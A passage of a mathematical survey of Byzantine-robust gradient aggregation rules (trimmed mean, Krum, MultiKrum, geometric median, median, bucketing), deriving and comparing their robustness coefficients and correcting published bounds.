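The rules rank in a different order in each column, and the order changes where two of the formulas are equal. GM has a smaller proved coefficient than Krum when $r<1/2$ ($f<n/4$). CWTM has a smaller proved coefficient than Krum when $r<1$ ($f<n/3$), and a smaller one than GM when $r<2$ ($f<2n/5$).

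Choosing a rule by these thresholds would be a mistake because they come from comparing upper bounds. With 24 Byzantine workers among 100, the bound is 8.54 for GM and 8.77 for Krum, so GM appears better. Choosing the best $\alpha$ in the proof for Krum lowers its bound to 8.52, which reverses the order without changing either rule.

### The exact coefficient of the trimmed mean

The bound for CWTM is loose by a factor of at least 6. The Cauchy–Schwarz step in its proof allows all $3f$ deviations to push the output in the same direction, which cannot happen. A surviving Byzantine value that pushes the output up lies below a discarded honest value, and discarding that honest value pulls the output down by at least as much.

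Bareilles and colleagues pose the exact $\kappa^\star$ of CWTM as an open problem, but a short proof settles it. The proof begins with a step that Farhadkhani and colleagues used in 2022. In the sorted list of all values, the value in position $f+j$ is at least the $j$-th smallest honest value, since at most $f$ Byzantine values can come before it. It is also at most the $(f+j)$-th smallest honest value, since adding Byzantine values can only lower the value at a given position. Averaging over $j=1,\dots,n-2f$ shows that CWTM lies between the average of the $n-2f$ smallest honest values and the average of the $n-2f$ largest.

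It remains to bound how far the average of some honest vectors can be from the average of all of them. Let $U$ contain $u$ of the $n-f$ members of $S$, and let $a=\|\bar{x}_U-\bar{x}_S\|$. The other $n-f-u$ honest vectors must balance this shift, so their average is at distance $ua/(n-f-u)$ from $\bar{x}_S$ on the opposite side. The squared deviations of the two groups therefore add up to at least

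$$ua^2+\frac{u^2a^2}{n-f-u}=\frac{u(n-f)}{n-f-u}\,a^2 ,$$

and they add up to exactly $(n-f)V$. This gives the subset bound

$$\|\bar{x}_U-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{n-f-u}{u}\,V .$$

For $u=n-2f$ the right-hand side is $rV$. CWTM lies between two averages of that size, so its squared error is at most $rV$ as well. No rule can have a smaller coefficient than $r$, so

$$\kappa^\star(\mathrm{CWTM})=\frac{f}{n-2f}$$

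for every $f<n/2$. The top row of the table is therefore CWTM's true coefficient. In the running case it is 0.056 instead of 0.35, and with 45 Byzantine workers it is 4.5 instead of 148.5. By this measure no rule beats the trimmed mean at any Byzantine fraction, and the thresholds of $n/3$ and $2n/5$ were artifacts of the proofs. The result concerns the total variance, so CWTM's weakness against the stricter measure, the largest eigenvalue, remains.

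The subset bound also improves the other certificates. At least half of the received numbers are greater than or equal to the median, and at least $n/2-f$ of these are honest. The median is thus at most the average of those honest values, and by symmetry at least the average of the honest values on the other side. With $u=n/2-f$, the subset bound gives

$$\kappa^\star(\mathrm{CWMed})\le\frac{n}{n-2f},$$

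or 1.11 in the running case, where the lower bound is 1.07. For odd $n$, at least $(n+1)/2$ numbers are greater than or equal to the median, and the argument then gives exactly the lower bound $(n-1)/(n-2f+1)$.

For Krum, the loss occurs where the proof compares the output with one honest neighbor at a time. Let $U$ be the set of all honest neighbors of an input $x$. The squared distance from $x$ to $\bar{x}_U$ is at most $(1+r)s(x)$, and the subset bound limits the squared distance from $\bar{x}_U$ to $\bar{x}_S$ to $rV$. By the triangle inequality,

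$$\|x-\bar{x}_S\|\le\sqrt{(1+r)\,s(x)}+\sqrt{rV} .$$

Krum's output has $s(x)\le2V$, so $\kappa\le\big(\sqrt{2(1+r)}+\sqrt r\big)^2$. This is 2.85 in the running case, less than half the published 6.15.

### MultiKrum and the exchange argument

For MultiKrum with $m\le n-f$ selected inputs, Bareilles and colleagues prove the upper bound

$$\kappa\le(1+r)\min\Big\{(1+\sqrt2)^2,\ \Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2f}{m}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2f}{m}}+\tfrac fm\Big)^2\Big\} .$$

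The paper's main theorem states this bound with the inequality reversed, but the proof shows an upper bound. In the running case, the bound equals Krum's 6.15 up to $m=31$, then decreases to 1.92 at $m=95$, the largest $m$ it covers. The paper puts the start of the decrease at about $0.17n$, but that is the limit as the Byzantine fraction goes to zero.

For $m=n-f$, an example also gives a lower bound on MultiKrum's coefficient. Suppose five honest workers send $-1$, the other 90 send 0, and the five Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. The Byzantine values score slightly lower than the $-1$s because they are slightly closer to the zeros. MultiKrum therefore keeps them, discards the five honest $-1$s and returns about $+0.053$, while the honest mean is $-0.053$. The squared error is 0.22 times the honest variance. The same construction for general $n$ and $f$ gives $\kappa^\star\ge4f/(n-2f)$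 whenever $n>3f$, which is four times the universal lower bound.

The gap between MultiKrum's lower bound of 0.22 and upper bound of 1.92 does not close as $f/n$ falls to zero, because the lower bound falls to zero but the upper bound falls only to 1. The published bounds thus do not show that MultiKrum is order-optimal, or even that it avoids the constant limit that applies to Krum. The upper bound stops at 1 because the proof separately bounds the honest and Byzantine vectors that MultiKrum keeps. In the running case, MultiKrum keeps at least 90 honest vectors, and the proof allows all their deviations to point the same way. Most of these deviations cancel, since the deviations of all 95 honest vectors sum to zero.

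An exchange argument, which the paper does not contain, uses this cancellation. Let $M$ be the set of $n-f$ inputs that MultiKrum averages. Since $M$ and $S$ have the same size, the set $A=M\setminus S$ of chosen outsiders and the set $D=S\setminus M$ of dropped honest inputs have the same number of members, $q\le f$. Then

$$\bar{x}_M-\bar{x}_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\Big[\sum_{i\in A}e_i-\sum_{i\in D}e_i\Big] .$$

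At most $2f$ vectors remain on the right, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives

$$\|\bar{x}_M-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{2f}{(n-f)^2}\Big[\sum_{i\in A}\|e_i\|^2+\sum_{i\in D}\|e_i\|^2\Big] .$$

The sum over $D$ is at most $(n-f)V$ because $D$ is part of $S$. Two lemmas of Bareilles and colleagues control the sum over $A$. One extends the score bound for Krum: the scores of the inputs in $M$ average at most $2V$, so the scores in $A$ add up to at most $2(n-f)V$. The other bounds any vector's distance to the honest mean by its score, for every $\alpha>0$:

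$$\|x-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le(1+r)\Big[(1+\alpha)\,s(x)+\Big(1+\frac1\alpha\Big)V\Big] .$$

Add this up over the $q$ members of $A$ and choose the best $\alpha$. The sum over $A$ is then at most $(1+r)\big(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt f\big)^2V$. Substituting both bounds gives

$$\kappa\le\frac{2f}{n-f}\left[1+\frac{\big(\sqrt{2(n-f)}+\sqrt f\big)^2}{n-2f}\right] ,$$

which is 0.41 in the running case. When $f/n$ is small, this is about $6f/n$, so MultiKrum with $m=n-f$ is order-optimal.

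Three refinements nearly close the remaining gap:

- MultiKrum prefers every outsider in $A$ to every dropped input in $D$, so the scores in $A$ add up to no more than those in $D$. An honest input's score is at most $\|e_i\|^2+V$, so the total is at most $nV$ instead of $2(n-f)V$.
- The sharper distance bound from the improved proof for Krum can replace the lemma with $\alpha$.
- The triangle inequality can combine the sums over $A$ and $D$, with Cauchy–Schwarz applied to each separately.

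Together they give

$$\kappa\le\frac{f}{n-f}\left[1+\frac{\sqrt n+f/\sqrt{n-f}}{\sqrt{n-2f}}\right]^2 ,$$

or 0.234 in the running case. The lower bound is 0.222, so this determines MultiKrum's $\kappa^\star$ to within about 5%. For small $f/n$, both bounds are close to $4f/n$.

In the abstract published at the ICLR 2026 conference, Bareilles and colleagues call their result the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This is true of (f,κ)-robustness. But Farhadkhani and colleagues had already proved (f,λ)-resilient averaging in 2022 for a variant they call Multi-Krum\*, which scores inputs in the same way. For $m=n-f$ their coefficient is

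$$\lambda=\frac{f}{n-f}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{n-f}{n-2f}}\right) ,$$

so in the running case the error is at most 0.107 times the honest diameter. Their proof also matches chosen inputs against honest ones, though it measures the differences by the diameter.

### The Huber estimator

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) analyzes a rule based on the Huber estimator, a classical compromise between the mean and the median. The rule repeats the centered clipping step, but sets the radius $\tau$ to the $2f$-th largest distance from the current guess $y$ to an input (the tenth largest in the running case), which the server can compute. It also divides the sum of the shortened differences by $n-f$ instead of $n$.

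This radius balances the harm from the two sources of error. The Byzantine inputs can together move the sum by at most $f\tau$. Clipping also shortens the honest inputs, which loses the part of each distance beyond $\tau$. At least $f$ of the $2f$ farthest inputs are honest, so subtracting $\tau$ from each of their distances saves at least $f\tau$, enough to pay for the Byzantine inputs. What remains is at most the sum of the distances from $y$ to the honest inputs among the $2f$ farthest. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the new guess $y'$ satisfies

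$$\|y'-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le\frac{2f}{n-f}\Big(\|y-\bar{x}_S\|^2+V\Big) .$$

Repeating the step brings the bound on the squared error down to $\frac{2f}{n-3f}V$, provided that $n>3f$. The coefficient in the running case is 0.118.

The rule reaches this coefficient only in the limit. If all honest vectors are equal, $V$ is zero and the criterion requires the exact answer, but some of the starting guess's error may remain after any finite number of steps. Gaucher and colleagues handle this with an additive tolerance. A full (f,κ) certificate requires a starting guess that already has one. If the rule starts from CWMed, whose coefficient is 1.11, the inequality above gives a coefficient of 0.129 after two steps and 0.119 after three.

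Gaucher and colleagues describe the formula that gives 0.118 as the tightest they know of. That value is below the 0.35 that the 2023 proof gives for CWTM, but about twice CWTM's exact coefficient. They also compare how many Byzantine workers each rule tolerates before $\kappa$ reaches 1, and report $n>5f$ for their estimator and roughly $n>25f$ for CWTM. But the 2023 formula for CWTM gives about $n>8.9f$, and the exact coefficient gives $n>3f$. In their tables, the entries for CWTM and Krum have $6f$ inside the brackets instead of $f$, so readers should check any coefficients they take from there against the 2023 paper.

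### Ranking by what the bounds can separate

The next table lists the best lower and upper bounds derived above for 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine.

| Rule | $\kappa^\star$ is at least | $\kappa^\star$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| CWTM | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Huber, three steps from CWMed | 0.056 | 0.119 |
| MultiKrum, $m=95$ | 0.222 | 0.234 |
| CWMed | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| Krum, $n-f$ variant | 1.07 | 2.85 |
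| GM | 1.07 | 4.46 |

The upper bound for MultiKrum lies well below the lower bounds for CWMed, Krum and GM, so MultiKrum is better than all three in the worst case. The intervals for CWMed, Krum and GM overlap, and their order remains unknown.

With 100 workers, MultiKrum has a smaller coefficient than CWMed up to $f=19$, because its upper bound is below CWMed's lower bound. The order is reversed from $f=26$ to $f=33$, where MultiKrum's lower bound $4f/(n-2f)$ exceeds CWMed's upper bound $n/(n-2f)$. At $f=30$, for example, MultiKrum's coefficient is at least 3, CWMed's is at most 2.5, and CWTM's is 0.75.

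## Converting one certificate into another

Papers often certify rules by different criteria, so comparing the rules requires converting the certificates. An (f,κ)-robustness certificate converts into each of the other kinds, although the angle guarantee also requires a large enough gradient. Conversions in the opposite direction can weaken the guarantee by a factor of order $n$ or fail. In the table, $\sigma$ is the total noise, the root-mean-square distance of an honest vector from the true gradient $g$. The last column is for 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine.

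| From | To | Constant | Running case |
|---|---|---|---|
| (f,κ) | (f,λ) | $\lambda=\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ | $0.71\sqrt\kappa$ |
| (f,κ) | (δmax,c), at $\delta=f/n$ | $c=\kappa n/(2f)$ | $10\kappa$ |
| (f,κ) | (α,f), if $\sin\alpha<1$ | $\sin\alpha=\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma/\lVert g\rVert$ | the same |
| (f,λ) | (f,κ) | $\kappa=2\lambda^2(n-f)$ | $190\lambda^2$ |
| (δmax,c), agnostic | (f,κ) | $\kappa=2c\delta(n-f)$ | $9.5c$ |
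| (δmax,c), agnostic, if input order is irrelevant | (f,κ) | $\kappa=2c\delta\,\frac{n-f}{n-f-1}$ | $0.101c$ |
| (α,f) | any of the others | none | none |

### From honest variance to distances between pairs

The honest variance $V$ is half the average squared distance over all ordered pairs in $S$, including each vector paired with itself:

$$2(n-f)^2\,V=\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2 .$$

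To see this, write each difference as $e_i-e_j$, where $e_i=x_i-\bar{x}_S$, and expand the square. The deviations $e_i$ sum to zero, so the inner products $\langle e_i,e_j\rangle$ do too, and the remaining squares sum to $2(n-f)^2V$. Allouah and colleagues derive two conversions from this identity.

The honest diameter $D$ is the largest distance between any two honest inputs, so $V\le D^2/2$. An (f,κ)-robust rule therefore has a squared error of at most $\kappa D^2/2$, which gives resilient averaging with $\lambda=\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. A footnote in the same paper states that $\kappa=\sqrt\lambda$ is sufficient for resilient averaging, which contradicts the proof in the paper's appendix. The correct requirement is $\kappa\le2\lambda^2$. For $\lambda=0.2$ this means $\kappa\le0.08$, but the footnote's condition would allow $\kappa=0.45$.

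For CWTM, whose exact coefficient is 0.056 in the running case, the conversion gives $\lambda=0.167$. This is about three times the universal lower bound of 0.053, which CWTM attains for one-dimensional inputs. But in higher dimensions the converted value is nearly exact. For example, suppose the 95 honest workers form 19 groups of five, and each group sends a 1 in its own coordinate and 0 in the other 18, while the Byzantine workers send 0 everywhere. CWTM drops the five ones in each coordinate and returns zero, but the honest mean has length $1/\sqrt{19}\approx0.229$. The honest diameter is $\sqrt2$, so the error is 0.162 times the diameter.

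To convert to $c$, we take expected values on both sides of the identity. If every fixed honest pair has an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$, then $\mathbb{E}V\le\rho^2/2$ and the expected squared error is at most $\kappa\rho^2/2$. Setting this bound equal to $c\delta\rho^2$ with $\delta=f/n$ gives $c=\kappa n/(2f)$.

For CWTM the result is

$$c=\frac{n}{2(n-2f)}=\frac{1}{2(1-2\delta)} .$$

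This constant increases with $\delta$, so its value at $\delta_{\max}$ also covers every smaller fraction. With $\delta_{\max}=0.1$ it is 0.625, compared with 4,000 for centered clipping, and CWTM doesn't need $\rho$ as an input. In the running case it is 0.56. Leaving out the pairs that match a vector with itself lowers it to 0.55, the smallest constant that any agnostic rule can have there.

CWMed, GM and Krum convert less well because their coefficients $\kappa$ do not shrink with the Byzantine fraction. If $\kappa$ stays near a constant, $c=\kappa n/(2f)$ grows like $n/f$. For CWMed, $c\approx11$ with 5 Byzantine workers among 100, and $c\approx501$ with one among 1,000. Allouah and colleagues state the conversion separately for each positive $f$, so getting a finite $c$ from it does not by itself make a rule a (δmax,c)-robust aggregator. If $\kappa$ is of order $f/(n-2f)$, $c$ stays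 bounded.

### The cost of converting back

Two honest vectors satisfy

$$\|x_i-x_j\|^2\le2\|e_i\|^2+2\|e_j\|^2\le2(n-f)V .$$

Hence $D^2\le2(n-f)V$, and an (f,λ) certificate gives $\kappa=2\lambda^2(n-f)$. For MDA, whose proved $\lambda$ is $2f/(n-f)$, this yields $\kappa=8f^2/(n-f)$, or 2.1 in the running case.

A better proof could not remove the factor of order $n$, as an example with MDA shows. In this example, 90 honest workers send the origin of the plane, three send a point just to its left, and two send $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. All five Byzantine workers send a point just to the left of $(2,0)$. The honest diameter is 2. MDA finds a subset with a slightly smaller diameter by dropping the five honest vectors that are not at the origin and keeping every Byzantine one. It returns about $(0.105,0)$, although the honest mean is almost zero. The honest variance is about $2/95$, so the relative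 error (squared error divided by variance) is 0.53.

For any $f\ge2$, the same construction gives $\kappa^\star\ge2f^2/(n-f)$. If 5% of the workers are Byzantine, this lower bound rises from 0.53 with 100 workers to 5.3 with 1,000, while MDA's $\lambda$ stays at 0.105. MDA is therefore order-optimal when measured by $\lambda$, but its $\kappa^\star$ grows without bound as workers are added with a fixed fraction of them Byzantine.

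Recovering $\kappa$ from $c$ appears to loosen the bound as much. Fixed vectors are a special case of random ones, and for them the smallest valid $\rho$ is the diameter $D$. An agnostic certificate therefore bounds the squared error by $c\delta D^2\le2c\delta(n-f)V$. Converting $\kappa$ to $c$ and back in this way multiplies $\kappa$ by $n-f$, which is 95 in the running case.

The restriction to agnostic rules matters, as *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* shows with a counterexample for centered clipping with a fixed radius $\tau$. Suppose all honest workers send 0, the Byzantine workers send $\tau/2$, and the rule starts from 0. Every input is within the clipping radius, so the rule returns the plain average, $0.025\tau$ in the running case, however many times the server repeats the step. The honest variance is zero, so no finite $\kappa$ allows this error.

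For most agnostic rules, the earlier shuffling argument removes the factor of order $n$. If the output does not depend on the order of the inputs, the certificate still holds when the average squared distance over pairs of different honest workers replaces $\rho^2$. By the identity, this average is

$$\frac{1}{(n-f)(n-f-1)}\sum_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|^2=\frac{2(n-f)}{n-f-1}\,V .$$

The certificate then gives $\kappa=2c\delta(n-f)/(n-f-1)$, so the conversion loses almost nothing. It also carries MDA's weakness over to $c$, which must be at least 5.2 in the running case.

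The version of the criterion that averages over pairs needs no shuffling, because its spread measure is already the left-hand side above. For a deterministic rule and a given $f$, it is the same condition as (f,κ)-robustness with

$$c\delta=\frac{\kappa}{2}\Big(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\Big) ,$$

or $0.495\kappa$ in the running case. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* uses this correspondence to compare its algorithm with a competitor, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, in terms of $\kappa$. One difference remains for rules that make random choices. A (δmax,c) certificate bounds their error only on average over those choices, so the converted certificate does too, whereas (f,κ)-robustness bounds every output.

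### From error to angle

Suppose that the honest vectors are independent draws with mean $g$ and total noise $\sigma$. The honest set is fixed before the draw, so $\mathbb{E}\bar{x}_S=g$. An (f,κ)-robust rule then satisfies

$$\|\mathbb{E}F-g\|=\|\mathbb{E}(F-\bar{x}_S)\|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|F-\bar{x}_S\|^2}\le\sqrt{\kappa\,\mathbb{E}V}\le\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma .$$

The expected output lies in a ball of radius $\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma$ around the gradient. If this radius is less than $\|g\|$, the first condition of (α,f)-Byzantine resilience holds with $\sin\alpha=\sqrt\kappa\,\sigma/\|g\|$. This argument avoids the gap in the original proof for Krum, because the honest mean involves no selection.

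The moment condition follows from the triangle inequality. Both $\|\bar{x}_S\|$ and $\sqrt V$ are at most the root-mean-square length of the honest vectors, so

$$\|F\|\le\|\bar{x}_S\|+\sqrt{\kappa V}\le(1+\sqrt\kappa)\Big(\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2} .$$

Raising this to the power $r$ and using Jensen's inequality gives $\mathbb{E}\|F\|^r\le(1+\sqrt\kappa)^r\,\mathbb{E}\|G\|^r$ for every $r\ge2$, where $G$ is a single honest draw. The second condition requires the bound only for $r=2,3,4$.

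Bareilles and colleagues credit Allouah and colleagues with showing that (f,κ)-robustness implies (α,f)-Byzantine resilience. But where Allouah and colleagues claim to unify earlier criteria, they name only resilient averaging and (δmax,c)-robust aggregation, and the corresponding part of their appendix proves only those two links. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* does prove the angle condition, but it bounds only the second moment.

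That proof also covers workers with different data. Under a heterogeneity bound $G^2$, it replaces $\sigma^2$ with $\sigma^2+G^2$, whereas Krum's original theorem required identical distributions. For gradients too small for the angle condition, the paper offers a weaker inequality that holds at every $\theta$:

$$\langle\mathbb{E}F,g\rangle\ge\tfrac12\|g\|^2-\tfrac12\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2) .$$

The implication is false without a condition on the gradient. Krum is (f,κ)-robust, yet it returns $-0.1g$ in the earlier attack with noise of 1.2 times the gradient norm.

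Even so, the conversion improves Krum's angle certificate. In the running case, the 2023 coefficient of 6.33 gives $\sqrt\kappa\approx2.5$, compared with the original constant of 15.9. If the noise of one example is ten times the gradient norm, the required batch size per worker falls from about 25,400 examples to about 630.

The 2023 coefficient is for the $n-f$ variant of Krum, but the earlier, sharper proof for that variant also works for the original with small changes. With 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, the original scores each input over 94 vectors including itself, and at least 89 of these are honest. The squared distance from the output to the average of its honest neighbors is at most $2.11V$, and the squared distance from that average to the honest mean is at most $0.07V$ by the subset bound, so $\kappa\le2.93$ and $\sqrt\kappa\le1.71$.

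The original Krum therefore keeps its angle guarantee for noise up to 0.58 times the gradient norm, about nine times the limit in the 2017 theorem. The attack above needs noise of about 1.05 times the norm, so Krum's true threshold is now known to within a factor of 1.8, down from 17.

The same route repairs the angle certificate for MDA, whose published constant of $\sqrt8f/(n-f)$ was too small. Converting MDA's $\lambda$ to $\kappa$ and then taking the square root gives

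$$\sqrt\kappa=\frac{\sqrt8\,f}{\sqrt{n-f}} ,$$

or 1.45 instead of 0.15 in the running case. A worker that seemed to need a batch of 3 needs 211 under this certificate. CWTM does much better, with $\sqrt\kappa\approx0.24$ and a batch of 6.

### Why an angle certificate gives no error bound

Doubling the output of a rule that is both (α,f)-Byzantine resilient and (f,κ)-robust preserves its Byzantine resilience but not its robustness. The inner product with the gradient doubles, so the first resilience condition still holds with the same $\alpha$. The moments grow by at most a factor of 16, which the second resilience condition permits. But if all honest workers send the same non-zero vector $u$, the doubled rule returns $2u$. The honest variance is then zero and the error is not, so the doubled rule has no finite $\kappa$ and, for the same reason, no finite $\lambda$ or $c$.

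The doubled rule isn't dangerous, because a server that halves its learning rate takes the same steps as before. It fails the error criteria because they require an estimate of the honest mean, while the angle criterion requires only a useful direction.

CGE, which drops the $f$ longest vectors and averages the rest, shows the same separation without an artificial rescaling. It fails the error criteria in the earlier example where all honest workers send the same vector, but its output there still points in the right direction. Under the most damaging attack, in which the Byzantine workers send slightly shortened copies of the opposite vector, CGE still returns about 0.89 times the honest vector in the running case. With sampling noise, its output can fail to point in the right direction too.

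### Rankings that changed with the proofs

The next table compares the rules by criterion for 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, and models with at least 380 parameters. The 2022 $\lambda$ values come from Farhadkhani and colleagues. In all but the last two columns, a dash means the corresponding papers give no value. The last two columns give the best values derived so far. For mean-around-median, the 2022 formula gives $\lambda=0.105$ in one dimension, which converts to $\kappa=2.1$, and the coordinate-wise reduction extends this $\kappa$ to any dimension.

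| Rule | Original angle constant | $\lambda$, 2022 | $\lambda$ from 2023 $\kappa$ | Best proved $\lambda$ | Best proved $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 0.15 (too small) | 0.105 | – | 0.105 | 2.1 |
| MultiKrum, $m=95$ | – | 0.107 | – | 0.107 | 0.234 |
| CWTM | – | 1.03 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.056 |
| CWMed | 9.7 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| Krum, $n-f$ variant | 15.9 (original Krum) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.19 | 2.85 |
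| GM | 20.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.46 |
| Mean-around-median | 30.8 | 2.1 | – | 1.03 | 2.1 |

CWMed looks five times worse than Krum by the 2022 values. The $\lambda$ values derived from the 2023 coefficients, which come from new proofs for the same rules, reverse the order, with 1.5 for CWMed and 1.8 for Krum.

Most of the apparent gap came from the factor $\min\{2\sqrt{n-f},\sqrt d\}$ in the 2022 formula for CWMed, which Krum's formula lacks. For models with 14 or fewer parameters, CWMed is ahead of Krum even under the 2022 formulas. Dimension actually has little effect on CWMed's smallest valid $\lambda$, which is at least 0.52 for one-dimensional inputs and at most 0.75 in any dimension. The lower bound follows from a list with 49 honest inputs equal to 1 and 51 inputs equal to 0.

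The angle constants and the $c$ values obtained from $\kappa$ rank rules in the same order as $\kappa$, because both increase with it. Diameter-based certificates can rank rules differently, and for CWTM no better proof will remove the disagreement. CWTM has a better $\kappa$ than MDA and MultiKrum, since its exact value of 0.056 is below their lower bounds of 0.53 and 0.22. But its $\lambda$ is worse than both of theirs when the model has at least 19 parameters, because the example with 19 groups shows that its $\lambda$ is then at least 0.162.

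This happens because the ratio of the squared diameter to the variance differs between lists. In the example with 19 groups, most honest pairs are equally far apart and the squared diameter is only about twice the variance, so a bound in terms of the diameter is at its tightest relative to one in terms of the variance. In the example that defeats MDA, two honest outliers make the squared diameter 190 times the variance, so an error that is modest relative to the diameter is large relative to the variance. If a few honest workers hold unusual data, as in federated learning, $\kappa$ is the more informative coefficient, and it favors CWTM.

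## Strengthening a rule by bucketing

Bucketing makes the honest vectors more alike before the server applies a rule. Karimireddy and colleagues introduced it to improve CWMed, GM and Krum, whose outputs reflect the majority when honest vectors are divided.

The server shuffles the $n$ received vectors at random, cuts the list into buckets of $s$ vectors, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the $\lceil n/s\rceil$ averages. If $s$ does not divide $n$, the last bucket is smaller, and the server should divide that bucket's sum by the number of vectors in the bucket. The printed algorithm divides by $s$ instead, which would shrink that average toward zero, but the proof uses the correct divisor.

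In the earlier example of 48 honest workers at $-1$ and 47 at $+1$, the standard deviation is 1, but the averages of honest buckets of five have a standard deviation of about 0.44. Most of these averages lie well between $-1$ and $+1$, so a rule that picks a typical bucket gives a result much closer to the honest mean. Karimireddy and colleagues observed this effect in a test with 20 workers, a few of which trained on false labels. Without bucketing, Krum almost always selected a Byzantine worker's vector, but with larger buckets its selections spread more evenly over the workers.

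### The variance lemma

A bucket is honest if all its members are honest, and contaminated otherwise. By the lemma, if the expected squared distance between any two fixed honest workers is at most $\rho^2$, then the expected squared distance between two honest buckets is at most $\rho^2/s$.

Karimireddy and colleagues state the last step of the proof without deriving it, but a symmetry argument is enough. Let $y$ and $y'$ be the averages of two full honest buckets, and pair their members as $(a_1,b_1),\dots,(a_s,b_s)$. Then

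$$\|y-y'\|^2=\frac{1}{s^2}\Big\|\sum_{k=1}^{s}(x_{a_k}-x_{b_k})\Big\|^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives $s$ squared distances and a set of inner products between different pairs. The shuffle is equally likely to place $a_k$ and $b_k$ in either order, and swapping them flips the sign of every inner product involving pair $k$, so the inner products have expectation zero. Each squared distance has expectation at most $\rho^2$, so their sum divided by $s^2$ has expectation at most $s\rho^2/s^2=\rho^2/s$.

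The argument does not require the honest vectors to be independent. It also works for any fixed list of vectors, with the expectation taken over the shuffle alone, and then only the average pairwise distance matters. The lemma therefore also applies to the version of the criterion that averages over pairs. Fedin and Gorbunov (2023) restate the bucketing theorem for that version in *Byzantine-Robust Loopless Stochastic Variance-Reduced Gradient*.

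The drawback is a larger share of bad inputs. One Byzantine vector is enough to control the average of its bucket, so $f$ Byzantine workers can contaminate $f$ buckets. Because bucketing also reduces the total number of inputs by a factor of $s$, the Byzantine fraction can rise from $\delta$ to $s\delta$.

### Choosing the bucket size

Suppose a rule tolerates a Byzantine fraction of up to $\delta_{\max}$ and, below that limit, has a squared error of at most a constant $C$ times the spread of its inputs. After bucketing, the error is at most $C\rho^2/s$, provided that $s\delta\le\delta_{\max}$. The largest size that meets this condition is

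$$s=\Big\lfloor\frac{\delta_{\max}}{\delta}\Big\rfloor .$$

If we ignore the rounding, $1/s=\delta/\delta_{\max}$ and the error is at most $(C/\delta_{\max})\,\delta\rho^2$, which is the form the criterion requires. Rounding $s$ down can double this bound, and the published constants leave out this factor. At $\delta=0$ there is no limit on $s$, so all the vectors go into one bucket and the server returns the plain average.

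GM tolerates any Byzantine fraction below one half. In the running case, $\delta_{\max}/\delta$ can therefore be anything below 10, so the largest allowed bucket size is 9. This gives 12 buckets, of which up to five are contaminated. All five Byzantine vectors land in different buckets in 39% of shuffles.

But the largest permitted bucket size is a poor choice here. With five of 12 buckets contaminated, GM's proof multiplies the spread of the honest buckets by 49, so the error bound is at least 5.0 times the honest variance $V$, compared with 4.46 times $V$ without bucketing.

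Better sizes follow from combining the lemma with (f,κ) coefficients. For a fixed list, an honest bucket has an expected squared distance from the honest mean of $v_sV$, where

$$v_s=\frac{n-f-s}{s\,(n-f-1)}$$

is slightly less than $1/s$ for $s>1$. Let $s$ divide $n$, and let $\kappa_s$ be the rule's coefficient for $n/s$ inputs, $f$ of them Byzantine. The rule estimates the average of $n/s-f$ honest buckets with an expected squared error of at most $\kappa_sv_sV$. That average leaves out $(s-1)f$ honest vectors, which moves it away from the honest mean by an expected squared distance of

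$$b\,V,\qquad b=\frac{(s-1)f}{(n-sf)(n-f-1)} .$$

By the triangle inequality, the total expected squared error is at most $\big(\sqrt{\kappa_sv_s}+\sqrt b\big)^2V$. GM's proof also works directly with distances from the honest mean, so the $\sqrt b$ term drops out for GM. The table gives the bounds for 100 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, as multiples of $V$. The Krum bounds are for its $n-f$ variant.

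| Bucket size $s$ | Buckets | Contaminated, at most | CWMed | Krum | GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bucketing) | 100 | 5% | 1.11 | 2.85 | 4.46 |
| 2 | 50 | 10% | 0.66 | 1.76 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 25 | 20% | 0.42 | 1.28 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 20 | 25% | 0.45 | 1.26 | 1.72 |

Bucketing certainly improves CWMed, because its coefficient without bucketing is at least 1.07. For Krum and GM only the upper bounds have fallen, and both are still above 1.07. If we ignore rounding, GM's bound is smallest when about 22% of the buckets are contaminated, which suggests $s\approx0.22/\delta$.

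Bucketing helps more when a smaller fraction of workers is Byzantine. With one Byzantine worker among 1,000, buckets of 200 leave CWMed with five inputs, one of them contaminated. Its expected squared error is then at most $0.0063V$, compared with a worst case of at least $0.998V$ without bucketing.

In practice, Karimireddy and colleagues recommend $s=2$. In a test with 53 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, larger buckets made training converge faster, but buckets of two were good enough.

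### The theorem and its limits

With $s=\lfloor\delta_{\max}/\delta\rfloor$, Karimireddy and colleagues prove these guarantees:

| Rule after bucketing | Expected squared error | Byzantine fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | order $\delta\rho^2$ | $\delta_{\max}<1/4$ |
| GM | order $\delta\rho^2$ | $\delta_{\max}<1/2$ |
| CWMed | order $d\,\delta\rho^2$ | $\delta_{\max}<1/2$ |

All three are agnostic because neither the shuffle nor the rules use $\rho$. For GM and Krum, the order matches the lower bound that holds for every rule.

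Krum's limit is one quarter because, as noted earlier, a bound for fixed pairs does not cover an output selected from the data. Replacing that bound with one on the most distant bucket would weaken the result by a factor equal to the number of buckets. The proof instead uses a version of Krum that scores each bucket over the nearest three quarters of all buckets. It sums inequalities for the output's honest and contaminated neighbors, and the result is useful only if there are more than three times as many neighbors as contaminated buckets.

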